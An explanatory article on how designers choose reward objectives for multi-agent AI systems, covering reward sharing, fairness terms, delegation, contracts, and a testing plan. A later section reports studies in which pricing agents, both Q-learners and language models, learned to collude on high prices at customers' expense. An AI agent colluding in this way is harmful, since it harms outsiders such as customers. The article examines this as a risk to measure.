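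A student who wants only money should cooperate with both programs in every round. Based on the programs' published probabilities, always cooperating with the extortionate program would earn the student an average of about 1.9 points per round, compared with 1 point for always defecting. With the generous program, always cooperating would average 3 points and always defecting 2.2. The gain from cooperating is slightly larger with the extortionate program, but always cooperating would also give that program about 3.7 points per round, nearly twice the student's score.

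In both groups, the students cooperated in 31.3 percent of the first three rounds. In the last three rounds, they cooperated 85.4 percent of the time against the generous program and 33.3 percent against the extortionate one. In simulations, selfish learners came to cooperate with both programs, whereas learners with the mixed rule cooperated fully only with the generous one, much as the students did.

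When people knew in advance that they were playing a computer, the difference between the two programs disappeared. That fits a concern for fairness toward other people better than it fits the alternative explanation, that the extortionate program was harder to figure out because it often defected on students who had just cooperated. With milder versions of the two programs, cooperation rates over the whole match were 39.5 and 64.8 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

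Refusing to cooperate cost these students money because the program never changed its strategy. Refusing would have been a sensible way to bargain with an opponent that could learn.

### Why an objective other than own payoff can pay

Economists explain such results by separating two effects of changing what a player wants. The direct effect is that the player makes different choices, which cannot raise its own payoff if it was already choosing the best response to its partner. The indirect effect is that the partner may respond differently. The player earns a higher payoff if the indirect gain is larger than the direct loss.

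The answer is easy to calculate for Kolumbus and Nisan's two firms. Their figures fit a market in which the price is 1 minus total output and each unit costs 1/2 to produce. Suppose one firm's agent gives the rival's profit a weight of w, while the rival's agent maximizes its own profit and adapts.

| Partner weight w | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
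| 1/2 | 0.020 | 0.040 |

The firm earns more if its agent puts a negative weight on the rival's profit than if the agent maximizes only the firm's own profit. The negative weight leads the agent to produce more, and the rival responds by producing less. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, giving positive weight to the partner's payoff can raise the agent's own payoff, because the partner can respond to conditional cooperation by cooperating more.

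Small changes to the objective are especially likely to raise an agent's own profit. If the firm produces 0.01 units more than its best output of 1/6 and the rival does not react, the firm loses only 0.0001 in profit. If the rival reacts, it cuts its output by 0.005, which raises the price and earns the firm about 0.0009. Near the best output, the direct loss is proportional to the square of the change, while the gain from the rival's reaction is proportional to the change itself.

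This reasoning underlies research on the *evolution of preferences*, which asks what people would come to want if those who earned more had more descendants or imitators. Güth and Yaari introduced the approach in 1992 with a game in which a taste for reciprocity was stable when players knew each other's preferences. Alger and Weibull (2018) survey later results in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* and report that when players know each other's preferences, pure self-interest is unstable in virtually all games, because some other preference would earn more.

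In Salahshour and Couzin's game, a positive partner weight can win in a single round because players see each other's weights. When R was 4.5, two players with w = 0.2 could cooperate and earn 4.5 each, but they would defect against a selfish player and lose nothing. If the weights were hidden, they could not tell whom to cooperate with.

According to Alger and Weibull, evolution favors pure self-interest only if preferences are private and the population is so large and well mixed that people with a rare preference almost never meet each other. If people with similar preferences meet more often than chance would allow, a partly moral preference can be stable even when nobody can see it. *Homo Moralis* (2012) describes a person who puts some weight on their own payoff and some on the payoff they would get if everyone acted as they do. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, such a person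 always cooperates if more than half the weight is on the moral part. The moral part differs from a weight on the partner's payoff because it depends on what the person would earn if everyone did the same, rather than on what the partner earns.

### Hiring someone who wants something else

People can also change the objective in a negotiation by sending someone else to negotiate, which economists call *strategic delegation*. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a binding public contract with a third party can serve as a commitment. A designer does something similar when training an agent on an objective that differs from the designer's own.

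Koçkesen and Ok (2002) give a small example in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*. Ann can offer Bob a low share ($5 for her, $1 for him) or a high share ($1 for her, $5 for him). (The names are added here.) If Bob rejects the offer, both get nothing. Bob would accept $1 rather than nothing, so Ann makes the low offer.

Now suppose Bob hires a delegate under a "tough" contract, which pays the delegate only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one. If Ann can see the contract, she knows that a low offer will get her nothing, so she makes the high one. Bob gets $5 minus the cost of the delegate, so he is better off if that cost is below $4. The delegate earns Bob more because its objective differs from his, since Bob himself would rather take $1 than reject it.

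But Ann may not be able to see the contract. If Bob secretly replaced the tough contract with one that paid the delegate to accept anything, Ann's offer would stay the same, so the tough contract would no longer get him a better offer. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) showed that under certain conditions unobservable contracts cannot serve as commitments, because they leave the possible Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged. One condition is that the person hiring and the person hired have the same preferences over income and effort. The paper also showed that the result can fail when the conditions do not hold.

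Koçkesen and Ok reply that Ann may still see that Bob has hired someone. Bob would have no reason to pay a delegate to accept the low offer, since he could accept it himself for free, so Ann can infer that the contract is probably tough. A low offer earns her $5 if the contract is not tough and nothing if it is, while the high offer earns her $1 for certain, so she should make the high offer if she thinks the chance of a tough contract is above 80 percent. But if she thinks Bob hired the delegate by mistake and the contract may well be weak, she makes the low offer, and Bob does better not to hire anyone. According to the abstract of *Unobserved Delegation*, the benefit of delegating can also depend on whether the interaction is repeated and on the chance that the other side sees the arrangement.

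### Partners that learn from behavior

In a repeated game, a partner can respond to an agent's behavior without knowing its objective. The selfish learner in McAvoy and colleagues' simulations never saw the mixed rule. It only tested whether changes to its own strategy raised its payoff, and the agent's conditional cooperation determined whether they did. Hiding the objective therefore does not remove the advantage, as long as the partner has time to adapt to the agent's behavior.

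Dridi and Akçay (2018), in *Learning to Cooperate*, simulated how rewards evolve among partners of this sort. Each individual inherited four reward values, one for each outcome of a donation game, and learned by trial and error to repeat moves that led to positive values. The points it actually earned determined how many offspring it had. No individual could see another's reward values.

Two kinds of reward did well. One was positive for mutual cooperation and negative for being exploited, and individuals with such rewards could learn to cooperate with each other and defect against defectors. The other was selfish, positive only when the individual defected. An individual that found cooperating rewarding whatever its partner did lost out to every alternative in Dridi and Akçay's mathematical analysis, though it could survive in some mixed populations. Similarly, the successful second goal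 of Finocchiaro and Mathias's evolved players gave no credit for being exploited.

In other simulations, Dridi and Akçay built the rewards from the payoffs, with a separate evolving weight on the partner's payoff. That weight was negative on average when the benefit of cooperation was small compared with its cost. When the benefit was large, individuals evolved to value outcomes that were good for both players, but mutual cooperation did not become more common. Pairs more often settled into one player cooperating and the other defecting.

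Matches of 50 and 150 rounds gave similar results, but with only 10 rounds, selfish rewards were the most common at every ratio of benefit to cost. Selfish agents needed to learn only one move, while conditional cooperators had too little time to learn to defect against them.

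## How should a designer choose the objective for a system of several agents?

The choice depends first on who controls the agents. If one designer trains all of them and they interact only with each other, joint payoff is a good starting point, because no outside agent can exploit them. If other people's agents take part, the designer's agents also need protection against partners that defect. If the task is a true contest, the designer should reward each agent for the difference between its payoff and its opponents'. In any of these cases, cooperation among the agents may harm people outside the game.

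### When one designer controls every agent

A company that runs a fleet of warehouse robots cares how many parcels the fleet moves in total, so it can train every robot on that total. But agents may not need to value each other's rewards as much as their own to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation is dominant if each agent gives its own payoff a weight of 1 and its partner's a weight above 2/3. Larger games have no payoff table for calculating this threshold, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated it by training agents.

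In their setup, each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other players:

new reward = s × own reward + (1 − s) × average reward of the others

The *self-interest level* is the largest s at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. It therefore gives the smallest share of reward that agents must exchange to bring individual and group interests into line. With n players, s = 1/n gives each agent an equal share of the total, which is the joint-payoff objective. The partner weight that corresponds to any s is

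w = (1 − s) / (s × (n − 1))

For two players, a weight of 2/3 corresponds to s = 0.6, so in the prisoner's dilemma each agent could keep up to 60 percent of its reward.

Willis and colleagues estimated the level in three steps:

1. They trained one agent alone in the game, then added players one at a time, rewarding each agent only for its own score.
2. They lowered s in stages and continued training at each stage. The stages corresponded to partner weights from 0.05 to 1.
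3. They found the value of s with the highest average total reward, then chose the largest s whose total was not statistically worse.

The test is hard because the agents start out selfish. If they stop acting selfishly once they share enough reward, cooperation probably does not depend on having agents that happen to cooperate from the start.

The three games came from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly when few are left in a patch and never grow back once the patch is bare. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose among four kinds of mushroom: one rewards only the eater, one rewards everyone, one rewards everyone except the eater, and one destroys mushrooms of the first kind.

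| Game | Self-interest level | Partner weight needed | Total reward one stage before the level | Total reward at the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.40 | 295 | 540 |
| Clean Up | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 4,173 | 4,613 |
| Externality Mushrooms | Not a social dilemma | None | – | – |

In Commons Harvest, the total nearly doubled in a single stage. The change in Clean Up was more gradual, and the estimate depends on the significance cutoff. Willis and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.1, so they rejected s = 0.29, which had a p-value of 0.06. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, the level would have been 0.29 and the weight 0.4. Each figure is based on only five training runs.

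In Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards slightly lowered the total. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so an agent that eats the shared kind benefits later when others eat it too. Selfish agents therefore already had a reason to choose it, but they learned to do so only when Willis and colleagues added players gradually. A designer who wrongly assumed that the game was a dilemma would have added an unnecessary social reward.

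The same procedure can be used to set w. The designer starts w at 0, raises it in steps, and stops when the total no longer improves. Willis and colleagues found that a weight slightly below the measured level could also produce cooperation, though more slowly, if the agents had not first learned to be selfish together. They recommend the measured level because it also produces cooperation in agents that have already learned to be selfish.

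### Dividing the credit

A full joint payoff can be a poor training signal even if it describes exactly what the designer wants. In a team of seven, an apple picked by any agent raises every agent's reward equally, so it is hard for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped. It may learn to do nothing while its teammates earn its reward, as a specialist could in Avalon-M1's training.

A smaller partner weight makes an agent's own contribution easier to detect. At the level measured in Clean Up, an agent values an apple it picks twice as much as one a teammate picks. When Willis and colleagues retrained agents that had learned the game alone, the self-interest level gave the best average result in both dilemmas, ahead of a full team reward. They suggest this is because agents could more easily detect their own contributions, but they did not test this directly. In the earlier stage-by-stage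 training, Clean Up totals averaged 4,613 at s = 0.25 and 4,313 at s = 0.18, a difference that could be due to chance.

A better weight does not solve every coordination problem either. In Commons Harvest, seven agents trained with a full team reward together collected less than one agent trained alone. Under this shared reward, all seven would have received more if one had followed the solo policy while the other six stood in an empty corner, but training never produced that arrangement.

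### When one agent bears the cost

In Willis and colleagues' Clean Up experiment, one agent became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples after the agents exchanged rewards. This division of labor may be fine for a robot fleet with a single owner, but it is a problem if each agent works for a different person or if the designer cares how rewards are distributed among the agents.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, measured this problem in a five-agent version of Clean Up. The most productive group, whose agents valued the others' average reward as well as their own, collected 1,530 apples per episode, but its poorest agent earned nothing and its two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning.

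Another group of agents learned from their own reward minus a penalty for inequality, which applied whether an agent was behind or ahead. Each of these agents took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. They collected roughly 12 percent fewer apples in total, but each ended up with about 270.

Sharing the work can also raise the total. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for the partner's reward with concern for equality in one formula:

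objective = (α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × partner's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here "own" and "partner's" are future rewards, and α is the weight on the agent's own reward. At ρ = 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values of ρ penalize unequal rewards.

The effect is large at the settings used for Cleanup, α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. Suppose two agents can divide 8 points. The objective is worth 4 if each gets 4, 0.02 if the agent takes all 8, and 1.3 if its partner takes all 8. The joint payoff is 8 in each case, so a joint-payoff agent has no reason to prefer the equal split.

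Wei and colleagues tested pairs of agents in a hard version of the game, where half of all cleaning attempts failed. They trained each kind of pair ten times.

| Result | Joint payoff | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which both agents cleaned | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Total reward per time step | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Equality of rewards (1 is fully equal) | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Cleaning actions per time step | 0.28 | 0.30 |

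The two kinds of pair cleaned almost equally often, but two part-time cleaners kept more apples growing than one full-time cleaner. In the normal version of the game, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs with the combined objective and in none with joint payoff. In Harvest, a game about restraint, the combined objective raised total reward per step from 0.58 to 0.72, but this result comes from only one random seed.

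The agents in this comparison differ in more than fairness. With an α of 0.3, an agent gives its partner's payoff more than twice the weight of its own, while the joint-payoff agents weighted both equally. Wei and colleagues also tuned α and ρ for each game. When they varied the two settings separately in Cleanup, more weight on the partner increased cleaning, and a lower ρ spread the work more evenly.

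These remedies work within an episode, but a job that loses points for whoever does it may need to rotate over many episodes. Mohamed and colleagues studied this in Escape Room, where some agents must lose 1 point to pull a lever so that others can leave and earn 10. In groups that learned to escape, the same members pulled the lever every time. Keeping a record of everyone's estimated rewards across episodes spread the loss among members, but the group then earned only about a quarter of the possible total, because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was.

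### When payoffs are on different scales

Adding rewards makes sense only if a point means the same thing for each agent. Suppose one agent earns 1.5 points per apple and another earns 0.5. An apple then adds three times as much to the joint payoff when the first agent picks it, so to maximize that payoff, the second agent should leave the apple to the first whenever both could pick it. This division may be right if the points measure real value, but not if they merely reflect how someone wrote the two reward functions.

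Fairness rewards can fail on such payoffs too. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence they receive. If that prisoner defects on a cooperating partner, the defector gets 5 years and the partner gets 3, so a direct comparison makes the defector look like the victim.

Their remedy is to compare each agent's result with its own possible range:

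adjusted result = (result − agent's lowest) / (agent's highest − agent's lowest)

The defector then scores 1 and the exploited cooperator scores 0, just as they would if neither had a record. In longer games, where the full range of results is unknown, the lowest and highest are those seen so far.

Demir and colleagues tested this in Harvest with five agents that earned 0.5 points per apple and five that earned 1.5. With a standard penalty for inequality, the low-reward agents stopped moving because they were penalized for falling behind even when they cooperated. With another standard fairness reward, the low-reward agents mostly used their beams to freeze the high-reward agents, which narrowed the gap. With the adjusted rewards, they no longer targeted the high-reward agents, and both groups left more apples to regrow.

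The adjusted penalty for inequality brought a similar improvement in Coins, where agents can take coins that belong to each other. Unequal agents trained on their own reward took coins of both colors and averaged a return of about zero. With the adjusted penalty, both learned to collect only their own coins. The new method also gave each agent its own social weight and used only local information about others, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the adjustment. An agent that has always done badly is also a problem, because its best result so far counts as 1 however low it is.

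Payoffs can also change over time, for example when demand rises or a sensor wears out. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change the threshold for w, because the threshold is a ratio of payoff differences. A fixed bonus, however, can become too small when payoffs grow. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) examined MATE, a method in which agents reward each other with tokens of a fixed value. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a token must be worth at least 1 point to make cooperation the best move. If all payoffs are multiplied by ten, it must be worth at least 10.

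Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, has agents exchange the difference between their rewards. If one agent repeatedly exploits another, the exchange swaps their payoffs, so the exploiter gets 0 and its victim gets 5. This makes cooperation the better move however the rewards are scaled. Over 20 runs per setting, DRIVE maintained cooperation under three schedules of changing rewards and recovered quickly from brief drops under a fourth. Cooperation under MATE deteriorated in most of the same tests. But DRIVE relies on agents reporting their rewards truthfully, and it does not protect against mutual defection if no agent follows the procedure.

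### When agents cannot see each other's rewards

All the objectives except own payoff require information about the other players' rewards. A designer who controls a simulation can supply this information, but different manufacturers of self-driving cars have no reason to share their cars' rewards with each other.

Mohamed and colleagues solve this by having each agent estimate others' rewards from its own experience. The agent learns a model that predicts its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what happened next. It then applies the model to records of what other agents observed and did. In Escape Room, an agent that has earned 10 points by reaching the open door can infer that another agent at the door has probably earned 10 too.

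They tried two ways of using the estimates. One adds a social term to the agent's reward. The other leaves the reward unchanged but reinforces actions after which the other agents did better than expected. The results varied by game:

- **Escape Room.** Five agents trained on their own reward never pulled the lever and earned nothing. The best agents using estimates reached the maximum total of 17, as did agents that saw the true rewards.
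- **Clean Up.** Agents using estimates produced about as much as those with true rewards. With a penalty for inequality, they produced more, and the poorest agent earned over twice as much.
- **Commons Harvest.** The best agents using estimates collected twice the total of own-reward agents, but less than agents with true rewards. The estimates were least reliable here, partly because a rare 50-point penalty dominated what the agents learned to predict.

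When each agent could see only a 15 × 15 window, the agents that used estimates to choose which actions to reinforce still cooperated, but those with an inequality penalty in their reward did not. This was because the agents with the penalty also tried to predict future rewards from a small part of the map, and reacted to inequality that didn't exist.

The method keeps each agent's rewards private, but agents still receive each other's observations and actions during training. It also assumes that all agents value the same things. When two of the five Clean Up agents valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1, the method still left the poorest agent better off than using the true rewards did. But those two agents ate about as many apples as the others, so they earned about twice the reward.

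### When other people's agents take part

A joint-payoff agent is a poor choice for an open system because an own-payoff partner can exploit it. The designer can instead train an agent to reciprocate, as Piche and colleagues did, or change the rules so that even a selfish agent gains by cooperating.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such rules in *CoopEval*. They told each of six language-model agents, based on models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to maximize its own points in four social dilemmas, and tested every combination of models. The table shows the share of the gain from full cooperation that the agents achieved. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which more successful models became more common.

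| Rule | How it works | Mixed population | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | Partners change, but agents see their past moves | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Repetition | The same agents play again with 80 percent probability | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | Agents can let a third party choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Agents agree on payments that depend on their moves | 80% | 100% |

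Contracts work by changing the payoffs. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose both agents sign a contract that makes any defector pay its partner 1.5 points. Against a cooperator, defecting then earns 1.5 instead of 3, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 1.5, and defecting earns 1 because the two payments cancel out. Cooperation is now dominant for an agent that maximizes only its own points.

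The agents had to propose and vote on the contracts and mediators themselves, so the figures also reflect how well they understood the rules. Cooperation rose under selection because models that handled the rules badly became rare. This is encouraging for designers, but selection only chose among the six agents tested and did not train new ones to exploit the rules.

The setting determines which protection is practical. A contract needs someone to enforce it, and mediation needs a third party that everyone trusts. Repetition needs neither, but it requires the same agents to meet again. Willis and colleagues' reward exchange can also serve as a contract between owners. For example, they suggest that fishing nations could share a fixed proportion of their profits, which would give each less reason to overfish.

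### When the task is a contest

A designer can check whether a task is a contest by asking whether a 10–10 draw would be just as good as a 30–30 draw. If so, the payoff-difference objective is appropriate. If the designer would prefer 30–30, that objective leaves out something they want.

The choice between payoff difference and own payoff matters when players can gain or lose points together but only their relative scores count, as in a two-player match where the higher score wins a prize.

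If only winning matters, the designer should reward the win and not the size of the lead. Suppose one strategy always wins by 1 point, and another wins by 10 half the time and loses by 5 the other half. The second has the larger average lead, 2.5 points, but wins only half its matches.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

Cooperation that benefits every player in a game can still harm people outside it. If two competing shops both keep their prices high, for example, they cooperate at their customers' expense.

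In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether agents trained to maximize their own profit would learn to collude. Two Q-learners repeatedly set prices for similar products, choosing from 15 possible prices after seeing both prices from the previous period. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

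On average, the agents closed 70 to 90 percent of the gap between the competitive profit and the highest profit the two firms could make together. Collusion was still substantial with three or four firms. When the agents gave future profits much less weight, most of the extra profit disappeared, as expected if cooperation depends on what the other firm will do next. Learning typically took hundreds of thousands of periods.

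A joint-profit objective asks for this result directly. Calvano and colleagues define the monopoly prices as those that maximize the firms' total profit, which is the joint payoff of the two players. In their baseline market, each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. By their demand formula, moving from the first to the second has these effects:

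| | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy from either firm | 94% | 73% |
| The two firms' total profit | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Customers' benefit, after paying | 0.72 | 0.33 |

The firms gain about 0.23 and their customers lose about 0.39, so their combined total falls. An objective that weighted customers and firms equally would set the price at cost.

However, high prices can persist for different reasons, and it is impossible to tell which one applies from prices alone. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models on their own profit in the same kind of market. They then copied a running market, forced one agent in one copy to cut its price for a single period, and compared the other agent's response with its behavior in the unchanged copy. The table shows results for one model, Qwen3-0.6B, paired with a copy of itself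 after training. On the price scale, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Training partner | Price level | Response to a 10% price cut | Does cutting the price pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 0.06 | None | No clear gain or loss |
| A program that copied the agent's last price | 1.17 | None | Yes |
| A program that often undercut the agent | 1.16 | Matches the cut | No |

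The last two pairs charged almost the same price and made the same profit, but only the last pair could discourage a firm from undercutting. This protection was weak, since it appeared in four of nine training runs and price cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, question whether punishment sustains high prices, even among Q-learners. When they paired agents from separate training runs and stopped them from learning further, coordination fell by 80 percent, which suggests that each agent had learned habits that fitted its original partner. They argue that collusion lasts because agents don't try profitable price cuts, rather than because no price cut is profitable.

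Mixing different kinds of agents can have a similar effect. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model sellers began to sustain high prices after an average of 195 rounds. When one of them played a Q-learner instead, prices kept drifting back toward the competitive level. Learning methods also differ in speed. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that agents with neural networks learned to collude faster than Q-learners, though only in some runs.

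Evidence from real markets also suggests that the pairing matters. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This finding fits the simulations, but it does not show what objective the software had or how it raised margins.

A designer of pricing agents for competing firms should give no positive weight to a rival's profit. This avoids directly rewarding collusion, but Calvano and colleagues' agents learned to collude without such a weight, so the designer still has to test what the agents learn. Anyone using a joint payoff should decide whose payoffs to include before training begins.

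### A test plan

No single match can show whether an objective has produced the intended behavior. A useful plan would include these tests:

1. **Self-play.** Run the agents with copies of themselves, and also with agents trained in separate runs on the same objective. A large drop with the second group would mean that the agents had learned habits specific to their training partners, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pricing agents had.
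2. **Cross-play with fixed strategies.** Pair the agent with always-defect, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat. This shows whether it protects itself, exploits generous partners and returns cooperation.
3. **Cross-play with exploiters.** Freeze the agent and train a new one to earn as much as possible against it. Piche and colleagues' tests showed that a partner trained this way can find weaknesses that ordinary opponents miss.
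4. **Forced defections.** Make one agent defect during otherwise cooperative play, and compare the response with an unchanged copy of the match. Tran and Yu's results show why the size of the defection should vary, since their agents deterred large price cuts but not small ones.
5. **Noise.** Reverse a small share of moves, such as the 5 percent that Finocchiaro and Mathias used, and check whether cooperation recovers. Repeat the test with part of the other agents' behavior hidden.
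6. **Changed payoffs.** First multiply all payoffs by the same number, which leaves the dilemma unchanged. Then change their relative sizes. If R falls from 3 to 2.6 in the standard game, the weight needed to cooperate with a cooperator rises from 0.67 to 0.92, so an agent with w = 0.8 should now defect on one.

For each test, the designer should report own, relative and joint scores separately. In Trust-and-Split, for example, Piche and colleagues tested three kinds of agent against an own-payoff partner. The joint-payoff agents had the best joint score but the worst own score, and finished 33.1 points behind their partner. A designer who looked only at the joint score would choose these agents even though they get exploited, while one who looked only at the lead would choose the own-payoff agents even though they earn least in self-play. In larger groups, the designer should also report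 the lowest individual score, which would have shown that one agent in Clean Up got no apples. If the agents' choices affect people outside the game, such as customers, the designer should measure their gains and losses too, because the players' scores don't include them.
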